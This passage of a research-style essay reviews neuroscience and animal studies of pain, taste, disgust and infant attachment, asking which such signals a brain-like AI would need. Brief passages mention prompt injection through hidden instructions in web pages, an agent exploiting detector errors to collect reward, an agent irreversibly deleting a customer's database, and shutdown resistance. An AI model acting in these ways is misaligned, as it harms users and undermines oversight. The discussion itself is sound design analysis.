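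That last observation matters most for AI. These patients could sense a pinprick and could have described it accurately, but they learned nothing from it because it wasn't unpleasant. A robot that logs every collision but attaches no penalty to any of them is in much the same position.

It's less clear where in the brain the unpleasantness comes from. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the insula cuts the somatosensory cortex off from the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* raises problems for this idea. The strokes in Berthier's patients often extended beyond the insula, and when the paper was written, no other study had found asymbolia after insula damage. Such damage made people less sensitive to pain in some studies and more sensitive in others. The patient in the title had lost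 most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides but still found pain distressing.

One patient can't settle the question, but this case is hard to explain if the unpleasantness is produced only in those regions. It fits better with Byrnes's view that the brainstem issues the penalty and the cortex learns from it. Asymbolia may also be broader than a pain disorder, since it can leave a person indifferent to verbal threats. The cases do show that a person can detect an injury and not care about it. Anyone building artificial pain should therefore treat the detector and the penalty as separate components, and expect that either could fail while the other keeps working.

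### Sweet and bitter

The route from the tongue to the brain is better understood, at least in mice. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* traces it step by step. Receptor cells on the tongue respond to sugar, and nerves carry the signal to a relay in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In rodents it then goes to a second brainstem relay, where it divides. One branch runs through the thalamus to the taste area of the insula. The other runs to the amygdala and the lateral hypothalamus. (In primates the signal skips the second relay and goes directly to the thalamus.)

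In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes interprets the brainstem relay as a taste processor for the Steering Subsystem, separate from the one in the cortex. On this view, the brainstem can reward the first drop of sugar a baby tastes, while the cortex learns which bottles, colors and sounds tend to come before sugar.

Sweet and bitter signals arrive at different places in the mouse insula, sweet toward the front and bitter toward the back. The neuroscientist Charles Zuker's laboratory used this separation to produce the effects of a taste without giving the mice anything to taste. The researchers used optogenetics, as in the hunger experiments, and let the mice wander between two chambers. A light activated the sweet area only when a mouse was in one of them, and the mice came to prefer that chamber. When the light activated the bitter area instead, mice came to avoid the chamber.

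*Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* explains that the sweet area sends its output to the amygdala's basolateral nucleus, and the bitter area to its central nucleus. In a later experiment, mice licked more at plain water when researchers activated the sweet connection and less when they activated the bitter one. When other researchers blocked signals from the insula to part of the central nucleus, mice failed to learn a task that used sugar as a reward and bitter quinine as a punishment.

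Fruit flies have an even more compact version. *From perception to valence* describes a pair of neurons named "fox". Flies chose between two identical portions of agar, a tasteless jelly, and a light activated the fox neurons whenever a fly ate from one of them. The flies ate more from that portion, even when both contained bitter quinine, although the effect shrank as the quinine became stronger. Activating the flies' sweet-sensing neurons instead produced only a marginal preference when the food was bitter. Changing the value of a taste seems to work better a few steps downstream of the sensor than at the sensor itself.

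These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to replace a trigger. The mouse in the lit chamber learned a preference without any sugar touching its tongue. But, as with saccharin, it got no calories.

The experiments are slightly hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch, because sweet and bitter have fixed places in the cortex, with fixed connections to parts of the amygdala that drive approach and avoidance. He could reply that the genome only has to determine where the nerve fibers arrive, and that adult mice could have learned the rest from eating. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing with evidence from newborn mice that had never eaten anything sweet or bitter.

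### Sugar without sweetness

An animal that has lost one trigger can learn the same preference from another. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on sweet signals. At first these mice showed no interest in sugar water, but after several sessions of drinking it they came to prefer the spout that had delivered it. Sugar also raised their dopamine levels, although they couldn't taste it. A calorie-free sweetener had neither effect.

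*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes part of the mechanism. On alternate days, the researchers gave mice that could not taste sweetness either sugar on one side of a cage or the sweetener sucralose on the other. In a later test, two groups chose the sugar side 70% and 79% of the time. A third group, which also lacked MCH neurons in the hypothalamus, chose it 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

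*Transient receptor potential (TRP) channels as drug targets* reports that mice can taste glucose in some ways that don't require TRPM5, so "sweet-blind" mice may not be completely blind to sweetness. But if this leftover taste were enough to produce the preference, we might expect the mice without MCH neurons to have shown some of it too.

Fat works in a similar way. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, from Zuker's laboratory, normal mice could choose between an artificial sweetener and a fat emulsion. They preferred the sweetener at first, but their preference changed markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the bottle of fat. The same switch happened when sugar with the same number of calories as the fat replaced the sweetener, so calories alone don't explain it.

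*Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* compared the energy intake of female mice with and without the TRPM5 protein, in kilocalories per mouse per day. The mice had either a high-fat diet alone or the same diet plus a ball of chocolate.

| Food | Normal mice | Mice without TRPM5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-fat diet alone | 16 | 13 |
| High-fat diet when chocolate was available | 9 | 10 |
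| Chocolate | 9 | 3 |
| Total when chocolate was available | 18 | 13 |

Normal mice ate more when chocolate was available, and half of what they ate was chocolate. Mice without TRPM5 ate the same total as before, and little of it was chocolate. They still ate for energy but lacked the extra appetite for a treat.

So the gut restores a lasting preference for whatever supplies nutrients. It doesn't restore the immediate pleasure of the first sip, the reason to choose a sweet food over an equally nourishing bland one, or the overeating. Unlike taste, the gut doesn't reward an animal for drinking a sweetener that supplies no nutrients, which makes it the better signal in that respect.

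This seems to conflict with the experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which thirsty animals didn't learn to peck for water that went directly into the stomach, but the tasks were different. The benefit arrives long after a peck is over, so the animal has little chance of connecting them. A side of the cage stays the same for a whole session, which gives a slow signal time to become associated with it. A delayed substitute may therefore work for learning where to go but not for learning exactly what to do.

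The mice also had an advantage that an AI wouldn't have, because evolution had already connected their gut sensors to the hypothalamus and the dopamine system. When researchers removed one link in that chain, the preference disappeared, so the mouse evidence is about a backup that the animal already had.

### Does concern for others depend on feeling pain?

A preference for sugar is simple to preserve. Compassion is harder to study, but people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have abnormal pain fibers, grow up without one of its supposed sources, ordinary physical pain. Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist in Paris, and colleagues tested such people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients knew as well as anyone which described situations would hurt, and they inferred pain from facial expressions about as readily as other people. But when they watched videos of injuries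 in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they gave lower and more variable ratings of the pain and felt less aversion. Patients with higher emotional empathy scores gave higher ratings, a pattern the researchers didn't find in the control group. In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched similar scenes. As Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, parts of the insula and cingulate cortex that researchers associate with pain became active in both groups. Empathy scores correlated with activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective only in the patients. Danziger told Science News, in *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, that empathy in these patients is "far from automatic", and they may be drawing on emotional pain they have felt themselves. It appears that people can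 care about injuries they have never felt, although they may underestimate an injury when the victim doesn't react. The patients are still a poor model of an AI, because they have known grief, hunger and rejection. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that a brain that develops without pain may organize itself differently.

Other researchers have temporarily reduced pain in people who normally feel it. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave about half of 102 volunteers an inactive pill and told them it was a strong painkiller. All the volunteers then received electric shocks and watched another person appear to receive them. Those who had taken the pill rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower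 and found it less unpleasant to watch, although they knew the other person had taken nothing.

In a second experiment, all 50 volunteers took the fake painkiller, and half also received naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Naltrexone removed the pain relief and brought empathy back to normal levels. Rütgen and colleagues concluded that people's empathy for pain is grounded in their own experience of it.

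People told that a pill dulls pain might guess what the experimenter expects to see. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this by telling 35 volunteers that their pills would improve the brain scan. The pill contained naltrexone in one session and was inactive in the other. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would make shocks more painful and increase empathy. Instead, on naltrexone, the volunteers rated their own pain 0.43 standard deviations lower and their distress at another person's pain 0.36 standard deviations lower. Their estimates of how much the other person was suffering didn't change significantly, and neither did their tolerance of ice-cold water.

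The two ratings moved together, which is some support for a link, but the theory predicted the opposite result, so it deserves less credit than if it had been right. Braunstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. Another group has found a similar reduction in empathy with acetaminophen, a real painkiller.

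Ratings also differ from compassion, which should make people act. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, 90 volunteers could spare someone pain by making a physical effort. The 45 who had taken a fake painkiller helped less often at the lowest level of help on offer, and put in less effort when they did help. The reported differences in empathy between the groups didn't replicate. Even so, a statistical analysis attributed the drop in helping to how unpleasant each volunteer found the other person's pain.

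If an AI needed a substitute for pain in order to empathize, the substitute might not need anything like a detailed map of a body. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) applied a fake anesthetic gel to the right hands of 45 volunteers and showed them pictures of injured hands. If empathy works by re-creating the sensation in the matching part of one's own body, the volunteers should have reacted less to injured right hands than to injured left ones. Their ratings and brain activity gave no evidence of this. So if one's own pain matters for empathy, its unpleasantness probably matters and its location doesn't.

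### Bitter drinks and moral judgment

People call both spoiled milk and corrupt politicians disgusting. Some psychologists think moral disgust developed from the much older reaction to bad food. In 2009, Hanah Chapman and colleagues found that the muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose became active when people tasted unpleasant liquids, and also when another player treated them unfairly in a game with real money.

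Two years later, Kendall Eskine and colleagues asked 57 people to drink a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water and then judge the characters in six short stories. One character cooks and eats his dead dog, and another is a politician who condemns corruption but takes bribes. The people who drank the tonic judged the characters much more harshly than the others did.

In 2020, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 separate studies (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the replication. A positive number means the bitter drink led to harsher judgments.

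| Comparison | Eskine and colleagues, 2011 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter drink and water | 1.09 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Bitter drink and sweet drink | 1.22 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |

People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness on average, so the drink doesn't explain the failure to replicate the original effect. One analysis found that it led to slightly harsher judgments than water, but fruit punch had roughly the same effect, so Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavor may be the cause. The replication's main weakness is that the six stories don't measure a single attitude very reliably, which could hide a small effect but is unlikely to hide one as large as the original.

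The broader literature also gives little support to the idea that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* pooled 50 studies that used smells, tastes, films and other methods, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which vanished after a correction for publication bias. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they made moral judgments. The ice water produced the harshest judgments, so general discomfort may matter more than disgust. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* found that people who had seen disgusting pictures too briefly to notice them were more lenient, by 0.53 standard deviations.

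Disgust doesn't seem to affect how ethically people behave either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three experiments with 1,239 people in total and found no effect in any of them.

### Why a failed experiment doesn't settle the question

All of these experiments test whether a taste or a pain changes a moral reaction within the next few minutes. A developer who wants to know what an AI needs to acquire values would instead ask whether the taste or pain helped to build that reaction years earlier. Finding no immediate effect wouldn't rule that out. An adult blindfolded for ten minutes still knows her colors, even though she used sight to learn them.

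For example, a child's disgust at rotten food could train one of Byrnes's short-term predictors, which could later come to respond to cheating as well, perhaps because the child's parents make the same face at both. By adulthood, the thought of cheating would activate the predictor without any input from taste. A bitter drink would then not change the person's judgment of a cheat, even though that judgment could never have formed without bitter or rotten food. We would expect the replication's result if this account were true, but also if taste had never had anything to do with morality.

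The same caution applies to positive results. The placebo studies suggest that people become less empathic while their pain is dulled. This could be because compassion grew out of pain in childhood, but it could equally be because one chemical system in the adult brain regulates several kinds of distress.

To learn about development, researchers need people who lacked the signal from the start. Danziger's patients come close for pain. An equivalent for taste is much harder to find, because a child who couldn't taste bitterness would still feel nausea, smell foul odors and see adults' disgusted faces. People whose senses fail later are less informative. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* finds altered responses to others' pain in people who have lost bodily signals, but its participants had long since formed their values, and the changes could also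 come from chronic pain or brain reorganization.

The developmental theory of moral disgust is therefore still possible, but it has lost much of its supporting evidence. The remaining evidence is mainly the shared facial expression and some weak correlations. In the replication, for example, people who found their drink one point more disgusting gave moral ratings 0.87 points harsher on a scale from 0 to 100.

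### Damage signals in robots and software

Byrnes counts pain, hunger and disgust among the drives that an AI doesn't need in order to be intelligent. He expects brain-like AGI to lack them unless researchers figure out how they work and persuade developers to include them. Robots are the natural place to try pain because their bodies can be damaged.

Engineers have built electronic skins that cover part of a robot with pressure sensors. In some recent designs, a light touch sends an ordinary signal to the robot's main computer, while a blow above a set threshold sends a stronger one directly to the motors, which pull the arm back without input from the computer. This closely resembles a spinal reflex, which also protects the body without necessarily teaching it anything. The robot can keep putting its arm in the same place unless the signal also reaches a learning algorithm as a penalty.

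A penalty can teach a program without a body to avoid something, as in the example of the stove, but it leaves out much of what pain does.

Unlike pain, a training penalty doesn't interrupt what the agent is doing. Pain takes over a person's attention and makes it difficult to continue with the task that caused it. A penalty changes the agent's future behavior through training, and the update may come thousands of steps later. Many AI systems stop learning once people are using them, so from then on they have no equivalent of the penalty. Such a system may have learned to avoid harmful actions, but if it takes one anyway, it has no reflex like the one that pulls a hand off a stove. It would need a separate mechanism to detect the harm and halt the action.

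A penalty is also over as soon as the program has subtracted it, whereas a sprained ankle hurts for weeks. A programmer could try to copy this with a pain level p that rises with damage d and then fades by a tenth at every step:

p(next) = 0.9 × p(now) + d

If the agent loses p at every step, an injury of size 10 reduces its reward by 10, then 9, then 8.1, and so on, for a total of 100. Nothing the agent does after the injury changes that total, so it has no reason to rest the damaged part. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards would therefore learn exactly the same behavior from a single penalty of 100 at the moment of injury.

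Real injuries, by contrast, increase sensitivity. Even a light touch on a sunburned shoulder hurts. A robot with a cracked elbow could similarly lower its pain threshold around that joint, say from 50 newtons to 10, until someone repairs it. Ordinary use of the elbow would then be painful, so the robot would learn to use its other arm, which a larger penalty couldn't teach it to do.

The hardest feature of pain to copy in software is its link to real damage. A robot's elbow can be cracked whether or not its sensors detect it. For a program without a body, it isn't obvious what would count as an injury. A crash or a corrupted file might, but an operator can usually restore the program from a backup, so the damage is rarely permanent. Researchers have asked language models to weigh points in a game against pain described in the prompt, but that description isn't connected to any damage.

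A software agent can, however, permanently damage other people's property. If it deletes a customer's only copy of a database, the data are gone whether or not the agent is penalized. Connecting a pain-like signal to such damage may be more useful than inventing injuries for the agent. The signal could stop the agent mid-deletion and leave it more cautious about that customer's files for the rest of the task. It would then interrupt and persist as pain does, and be tied to real harm. The psychology would be quite unlike that of a burn, though, because the agent would be reacting to someone else's loss from the start rather than learning to extend a concern for itself to others.

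One advantage of artificial pain over artificial hunger is that it gives the agent no reason to resist being switched off, as long as switching it off damages nothing. Repairs would be more of a problem, because opening a robot's arm would trigger every pain sensor in it. A technician would presumably need to disable the sensors first, as an anesthetist numbs a patient.

### Does an AI need taste?

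Taste lets an animal judge food while it can still spit it out. Signals from the gut come after swallowing and are slower, but often more accurate. The sweet-blind mice managed well without tasting sweetness when the foods on offer were safe, but an animal that can't taste bitterness may die from eating a poisonous plant before it can learn to avoid it.

Software agents take in things that can harm them, such as web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A quick, crude filter on incoming text would protect them roughly as bitterness protects animals from poisonous plants. The filter wouldn't have to produce a reward or a penalty, because it could block harmful text even if the agent never learned to dislike it. A counterpart to sweetness seems less useful. An agent that received a reward for every page that looked informative would soon be rewarded for pages with no useful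 information, much as saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy.

Moral disgust is the main value that researchers have tried to trace to taste, and the evidence for the connection is weak. It is also unclear whether a developer should want an AI to have it. Ghelfi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a disgusting smell reduced people's liking of gay men. Like the other effects, this one was momentary and may be no more robust, but people have often used the language of disgust to justify prejudice.

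Taste more plausibly influences social values through feeding. A baby usually gets sweet milk while someone is holding it, so the reward for sweetness could help make that person's face and voice attractive. Taste would then contribute to affection independently of disgust. But affection might develop without this reward, because the gut can also detect nutrients in milk, and the person holding the baby is warm, soft and talking to it.

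## Faces, voices and touch

Food, warmth, touch, faces and voices usually reach a baby together, so ordinary upbringing can't show which of them causes the baby to become attached to a person, or whether the baby could do without any of them. Since the 1950s, researchers have raised young animals without one or more of these signals, or with a crude replacement, and in a few cases observed how the animals later got along with others. These experiments come close to testing whether a substitute can trigger social rewards.

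Faces, voices and touch all help an animal find other members of its species. Byrnes thinks people are born with rules of thumb for this, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch, among other things.

### What newborns detect

Newborn babies look more at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at the same blobs turned upside down. The preference appears within minutes of birth, according to Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) in *Face detection mechanisms*, and one study reported it in fetuses. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face have the same preference. *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, which tested chicks and human newborns with the same pictures, suggests that the preference may be common to many vertebrates.

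Turning the pattern upside down doesn't change its brightness or level of detail, so newborns must be responding to the arrangement. It's less clear which part of the arrangement matters. *Face processing in animal models* lists an oval outline, more features in the top half than the bottom, and the right contrast between the features and their background. Kobylkov and Vallortigara doubt that top-heaviness is enough, because neither chicks nor newborn babies prefer top-heavy patterns in general. They think the brain has an inborn detector for the layout of a face. A short program could probably detect the same layout, but like the newborn's detector, it would also respond to objects that share the layout, such as some electrical outlets.

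Kobylkov and Vallortigara have recorded neurons that fit this description in young chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons responded strongly to the face-like pattern and much less to upside-down or lopsided versions. In monkeys, neurons in the superior colliculus, which is the brainstem's own visual system in Byrnes's account, also respond more to face-like patterns than to scrambled ones, but they respond equally to upright and upside-down patterns. If a brainstem circuit produces the newborn's preference, researchers haven't yet found the part that distinguishes up from down.

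*Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes two systems that the psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that babies use for faces. Conspec is an inborn circuit below the cortex that responds to the rough geometry of a face and turns the baby's eyes toward it. Conlearn, in the cortex, starts with no bias toward faces and learns to process them well from the examples Conspec keeps supplying. Babies change roughly as the theory predicts. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that the preference for simple top-heavy patterns is gone by three months, while the preference for real faces remains. Newborns already prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, which they can only have learned, so something like Conlearn must start working very early.

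The Conspec theory resembles Byrnes's picture of a crude innate detector that trains a more discerning predictor. In the original version, Conspec, the innate detector, stops working after early infancy, but a later version keeps it active for life. A designer who copies the arrangement has to choose whether the detector eventually switches off or stays active.

Newborns also respond to the way living things move. In a 2008 experiment by Francesca Simion and colleagues, two-day-old babies looked longer at dots of light that moved like the joints of a walking hen than at dots that moved randomly. The babies had presumably never seen a hen, so they must have been responding to something about animal movement in general.

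C-tactile fibers, specialized nerve fibers in hairy skin, respond best to light stroking at a few centimeters per second, about the speed at which parents stroke their babies. *Development of interoception*, a 2026 review, reports that infants whose mothers touch them this way tend to be more securely attached, even after accounting for the mothers' general sensitivity. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a baby who calms down easily may also get more stroking.

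### Attention is not the same as reward

A newborn may turn toward a face without finding it rewarding, just as people look up at a siren without wanting to hear it. The difference matters when copying these signals into an AI, because a signal that only directs attention determines what the system learns about, while a rewarding one also affects what it pursues. To show that a signal is rewarding, researchers need to see an animal do something to get it.

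The best evidence in human newborns comes from voices. In 1980 the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave babies less than three days old a pacifier connected to a tape player. The babies could change the timing of their sucking to hear their own mother's voice instead of another woman's, and most did. In a later experiment, DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked women to read a story aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies sucked in the pattern that played that story rather than an unfamiliar one, even when a stranger was reading it.

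The babies must have learned these sounds before birth. Perhaps the innate part is a rule that makes familiar speech rewarding, much as a young songbird's brain seems to reward notes that match its tutor's song.

The evidence that faces are rewarding comes mostly from adults. *Seven computations of the social brain* (Molapour, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which monkeys gave up fruit juice to look at pictures of high-ranking monkeys. But an adult monkey has had years to learn what high-ranking monkeys can do to it, so the result doesn't show that faces are innately rewarding.

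The evidence for an innate reward is stronger for touch than for faces or voices. People rate stroking as most pleasant at about the speeds that make C-tactile nerve fibers fire most, and infant monkeys will make an effort to hold something soft. *The Role of Affectionate Caregiver Touch in Early Neurodevelopment* suggests how touch might make other signals rewarding too. Skin-to-skin contact appears to raise a baby's level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. If this happens often enough while the mother is present, the sight or smell of her may come to trigger oxytocin without any touch. On this view, a face could at first only draw the baby's attention, and later become attractive through its association with touch.

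### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two laboratories have raised monkeys without letting them see faces in infancy. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infants from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred faces and could tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. He next let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became selective for the species they had seen, and had great difficulty learning again to tell apart faces of the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys are born with a broad idea of a face and that early experience narrows it.

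Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. Staff in welders' masks raised three macaques by hand, played with them several times a day, and gave them furry surrogates that moved in response to what the infants did. The infants could also hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain.

Normal macaques develop face patches, areas of the cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, by about six months of age. In the three deprived monkeys these responses were weak, inconsistent or absent, although the areas for hands, bodies and scenes developed as usual. The researchers also tracked the monkeys' gaze over 19 photographs of both faces and hands. Four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, while the deprived ones looked more at hands, which they had seen when they were fed and played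 with.

Arcaro and colleagues argue that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives. They also dispute Sugita's statistics. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but Arcaro and colleagues say that neither this difference nor the evidence that the monkeys could tell faces apart was statistically significant.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara think both results are compatible with an inborn face detector. It might lie below the cortex or consist of scattered cells that a brain scan would miss. Months without faces might also have disrupted it. The researchers didn't show the monkeys pictures with faces until they were 90 days old, and an early preference could have appeared and faded by then. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that disappears without experience is weak and hard to tell apart from learning. Settling this would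 take tests in the first days of life, like the experiments that settled it for chicks.

A learning system may become somewhat sensitive to faces without seeing any. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes an image-recognition network that was trained on pictures without faces but still developed a part that responded selectively to them, though less selectively than in a network trained with faces. Experience with other objects evidently provides some of what is needed to detect faces.

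Sugita studied perception, so we can learn little from his results about how such monkeys treat others. The three monkeys raised by masked caretakers later lived with other juveniles, and Arcaro and colleagues report that all three fitted in normally. They give no measurements of this, and three monkeys is a small sample. But if this is right, a monkey can become an ordinary member of a group without having seen faces during its first months. However, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the face areas of deprived monkeys never became as strong as those of normal monkeys, even after the deprived monkeys had seen plenty of faces.

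### Goslings that follow boots

Baby geese learn what their mother looks like during a few hours on their first day and then follow her everywhere. If she isn't there, they will do the same with a person, a boot or a box.

Byrnes sketches how this might work in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another post in his series, though he admits he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply. A simple detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like. During the critical period, each response trains a short-term predictor on whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops for good, and the gosling gets a reward for being near the thing the predictor has learned to recognize, and for planning to get near it.

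The crude detector only has to be right for a few hours, in a nest where the mother is usually the only large moving object. If there is a boot in the nest, the detector trains the predictor just as thoroughly on the boot. The gosling still stays close and follows, but this behavior no longer serves its purpose, because a boot can't lead the gosling to food or away from a fox.

The effects of early experience can last into adulthood. The zoologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches, and the male zebra finches later courted Bengalese finches even when females of their own species were available. Bengalese finches are attentive parents, so poor care does not explain this preference for the wrong species.

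Chicks have some protection against this kind of error. Johan Bolhuis and a colleague reported in 1988 that chicks imprinted on an artificial object could switch to a stuffed hen after spending time with one, while chicks imprinted on the hen were much less likely to switch to the object. An innate preference for hens seems to keep correcting what the chick has learned. Byrnes's simple version, in which training ends permanently, has no such correction.

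### Cloth mothers

In the 1950s many psychologists thought that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harlow tested this idea with eight newborn rhesus monkeys (*Love in Infant Monkeys*, 1959). Each had two artificial mothers in its cage, one of bare wire with a wooden face and one covered in terry cloth. Four infants got milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one.

All eight spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother. When Harlow frightened them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum, they overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother for comfort, whichever mother had fed them. Softness was clearly rewarding, and milk contributed much less to attachment than the theory predicted. Nielsen (2026) describes a current example in *A viral monkey, his plushie, and a 70-year-old experiment*. After his mother abandoned him, Punch, a baby macaque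 in a Japanese zoo, found comfort in a plush orangutan his keepers gave him.

Something soft seems necessary for this comfort. Infants that had only a wire mother became extremely distressed by unfamiliar objects and avoided the mother, according to *Attachment Theory*, a 2026 review. Timing also matters. Harlow kept four other infants away from both surrogates and monkeys for eight months. When he then gave them a cloth mother, it reassured them much less than it reassured the others.

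Harlow wrote in 1959 that the bond with a cloth mother appeared to be "essentially the same" as the bond with a real one. His tests supported this for clinging and seeking comfort, but they didn't cover what the infants would be like as adults. Sidowski and Lindsley's biographical memoir, *Harry Frederick Harlow*, summarizes what his laboratory found later. Real mothers were significantly better than surrogates at preparing infants for social life. Playing with other young monkeys was also important, perhaps more so than having a mother. Monkeys isolated for six months or more had social and sexual problems. When the females among them had babies, they showed few normal maternal responses, and some grossly abused their newborns.

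A soft object preserved an infant's attachment but didn't give the infant what it needed to become a competent companion or parent. Much of the damage came from growing up without playmates, and changing the covering on a wire frame couldn't have fixed that.

William Mason, another psychologist, tried making the surrogate move. Anderson, Mc Kenney and Mason (1977), in *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness*, followed monkeys that had spent their first year with either a moving or a stationary cloth mother. At four to five years of age, the females raised with moving surrogates resembled wild-born females more closely on nearly every measure. The males raised with moving surrogates held back when they first met a female and adjusted their behavior to the monkey they were with. Males raised with stationary surrogates approached more often, and adult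 females attacked and chased them more. Movement alone therefore improved social behavior years later, though these monkeys still had a restricted upbringing.

A living companion of another species may also be better than an object. In *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys* (Wood, Mason and Kenney, 1979), monkeys raised with dogs spent more time looking at pictures than monkeys raised with inanimate surrogates. Looking time measures curiosity about the world more than social skill.

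The staff in welders' masks showed the infant monkeys no faces, but they played with them and reacted to them, and the infants reportedly turned out fine. A stationary cloth mother had a face of sorts and felt pleasant, but it never reacted to anything. How a companion responds may matter more than how it looks or feels. The comparison is loose, since the studies were decades apart and the monkeys with masked caretakers joined other juveniles afterward. Still, it suggests that an AI that learned about people only from recordings would have something in common with a monkey on a stationary surrogate, because a person in a video can set off a face detector but never reacts to what the AI does.

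### A crude detector or an accurate one

Byrnes notes that developers can already build good detectors of faces and speech, so an AI doesn't have to rely on a crude template of three blobs to recognize a face. But better detectors don't necessarily make the AI safer.

A crude detector is simple enough for a programmer to understand completely. Its errors won't matter much if it operates only where almost everything face-like is a person, and a developer can arrange that more reliably than an animal can. The system could watch footage of real people while the crude detector trains a predictor. The developer would then stop the training before the system encountered dolls or cartoons. However, the predictor might learn something else that the people in the footage had in common. If they were all indoors and speaking English, it might respond poorly to someone outdoors speaking Portuguese.

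An accurate detector can still work outside such a nursery, so it can keep correcting the predictor, as the innate preference for hens seems to do in chicks. But an agent rewarded for triggering the detector can exploit its errors. Kobylkov and Vallortigara call the three-blob pattern a supernormal stimulus, an artificial signal that can trigger a response more effectively than the real thing. Image classifiers have supernormal stimuli too. Researchers have generated images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that a classifier labels as a familiar object with near certainty. An agent with a strong enough incentive to find people might find one of these images instead.

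It would be safer if detecting a person earned no reward by itself and only determined when other rewards apply, such as a reward for that person's happiness. But Byrnes thinks paying attention to people should probably be somewhat rewarding for the AI, as it is for humans, because otherwise the AI may seldom think about them. A small reward for attention gives the AI some reason to stare at people, or at pictures of them.

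The detector also has to accept pictures to some extent. Byrnes suggests having the AI watch a great deal of YouTube, where every person is a recording, so a detector that responded only to live people would never fire. But a detector that accepts recordings can't teach the AI that a person on a screen may have been filmed years ago. The AI would need to learn this from its general knowledge of the world, and the reward would need to depend on that knowledge.

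### People only, or animals too

The inborn detectors are not very species-specific, and Byrnes suspects that the human ones also respond to charismatic animals. This may be part of why people care about puppies. He is inclined to tune an AI's detectors to people alone. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them.

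That last condition is a serious limitation. Chickens on factory farms suffer because treating them better costs money. An AI that cared about animals only through people's wishes would inherit the compromises people make, including ones many of them regret. But animals vastly outnumber humans, especially if insects count. An AI that cared about every animal directly might reach conclusions that few people would accept, and its makers couldn't easily argue it out of them.

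Including animals also makes the detector harder to design. One that relies on fur and large eyes will detect pandas but miss fish. A list of species would avoid this bias, but somebody would have to make a moral judgment about which species to include.

### Meeting people through text

Many AI systems mostly meet people through typed messages, which contain no face, voice or touch. Several things could serve as the trigger.

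The simplest substitute for a face, voice or touch is the label that software attaches to a message to mark it as coming from the user. The system can always find this label, but the label identifies an account, which may belong to another program. An online shop's AI, for example, may spend much of its time negotiating with customers' AI agents.

A developer could instead train a classifier to recognize human writing. This is much harder than recognizing a face, because language models learn to write from human text. Such classifiers can also make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may do better, but a trigger with that flaw would often fail to respond to people writing in a second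 language.

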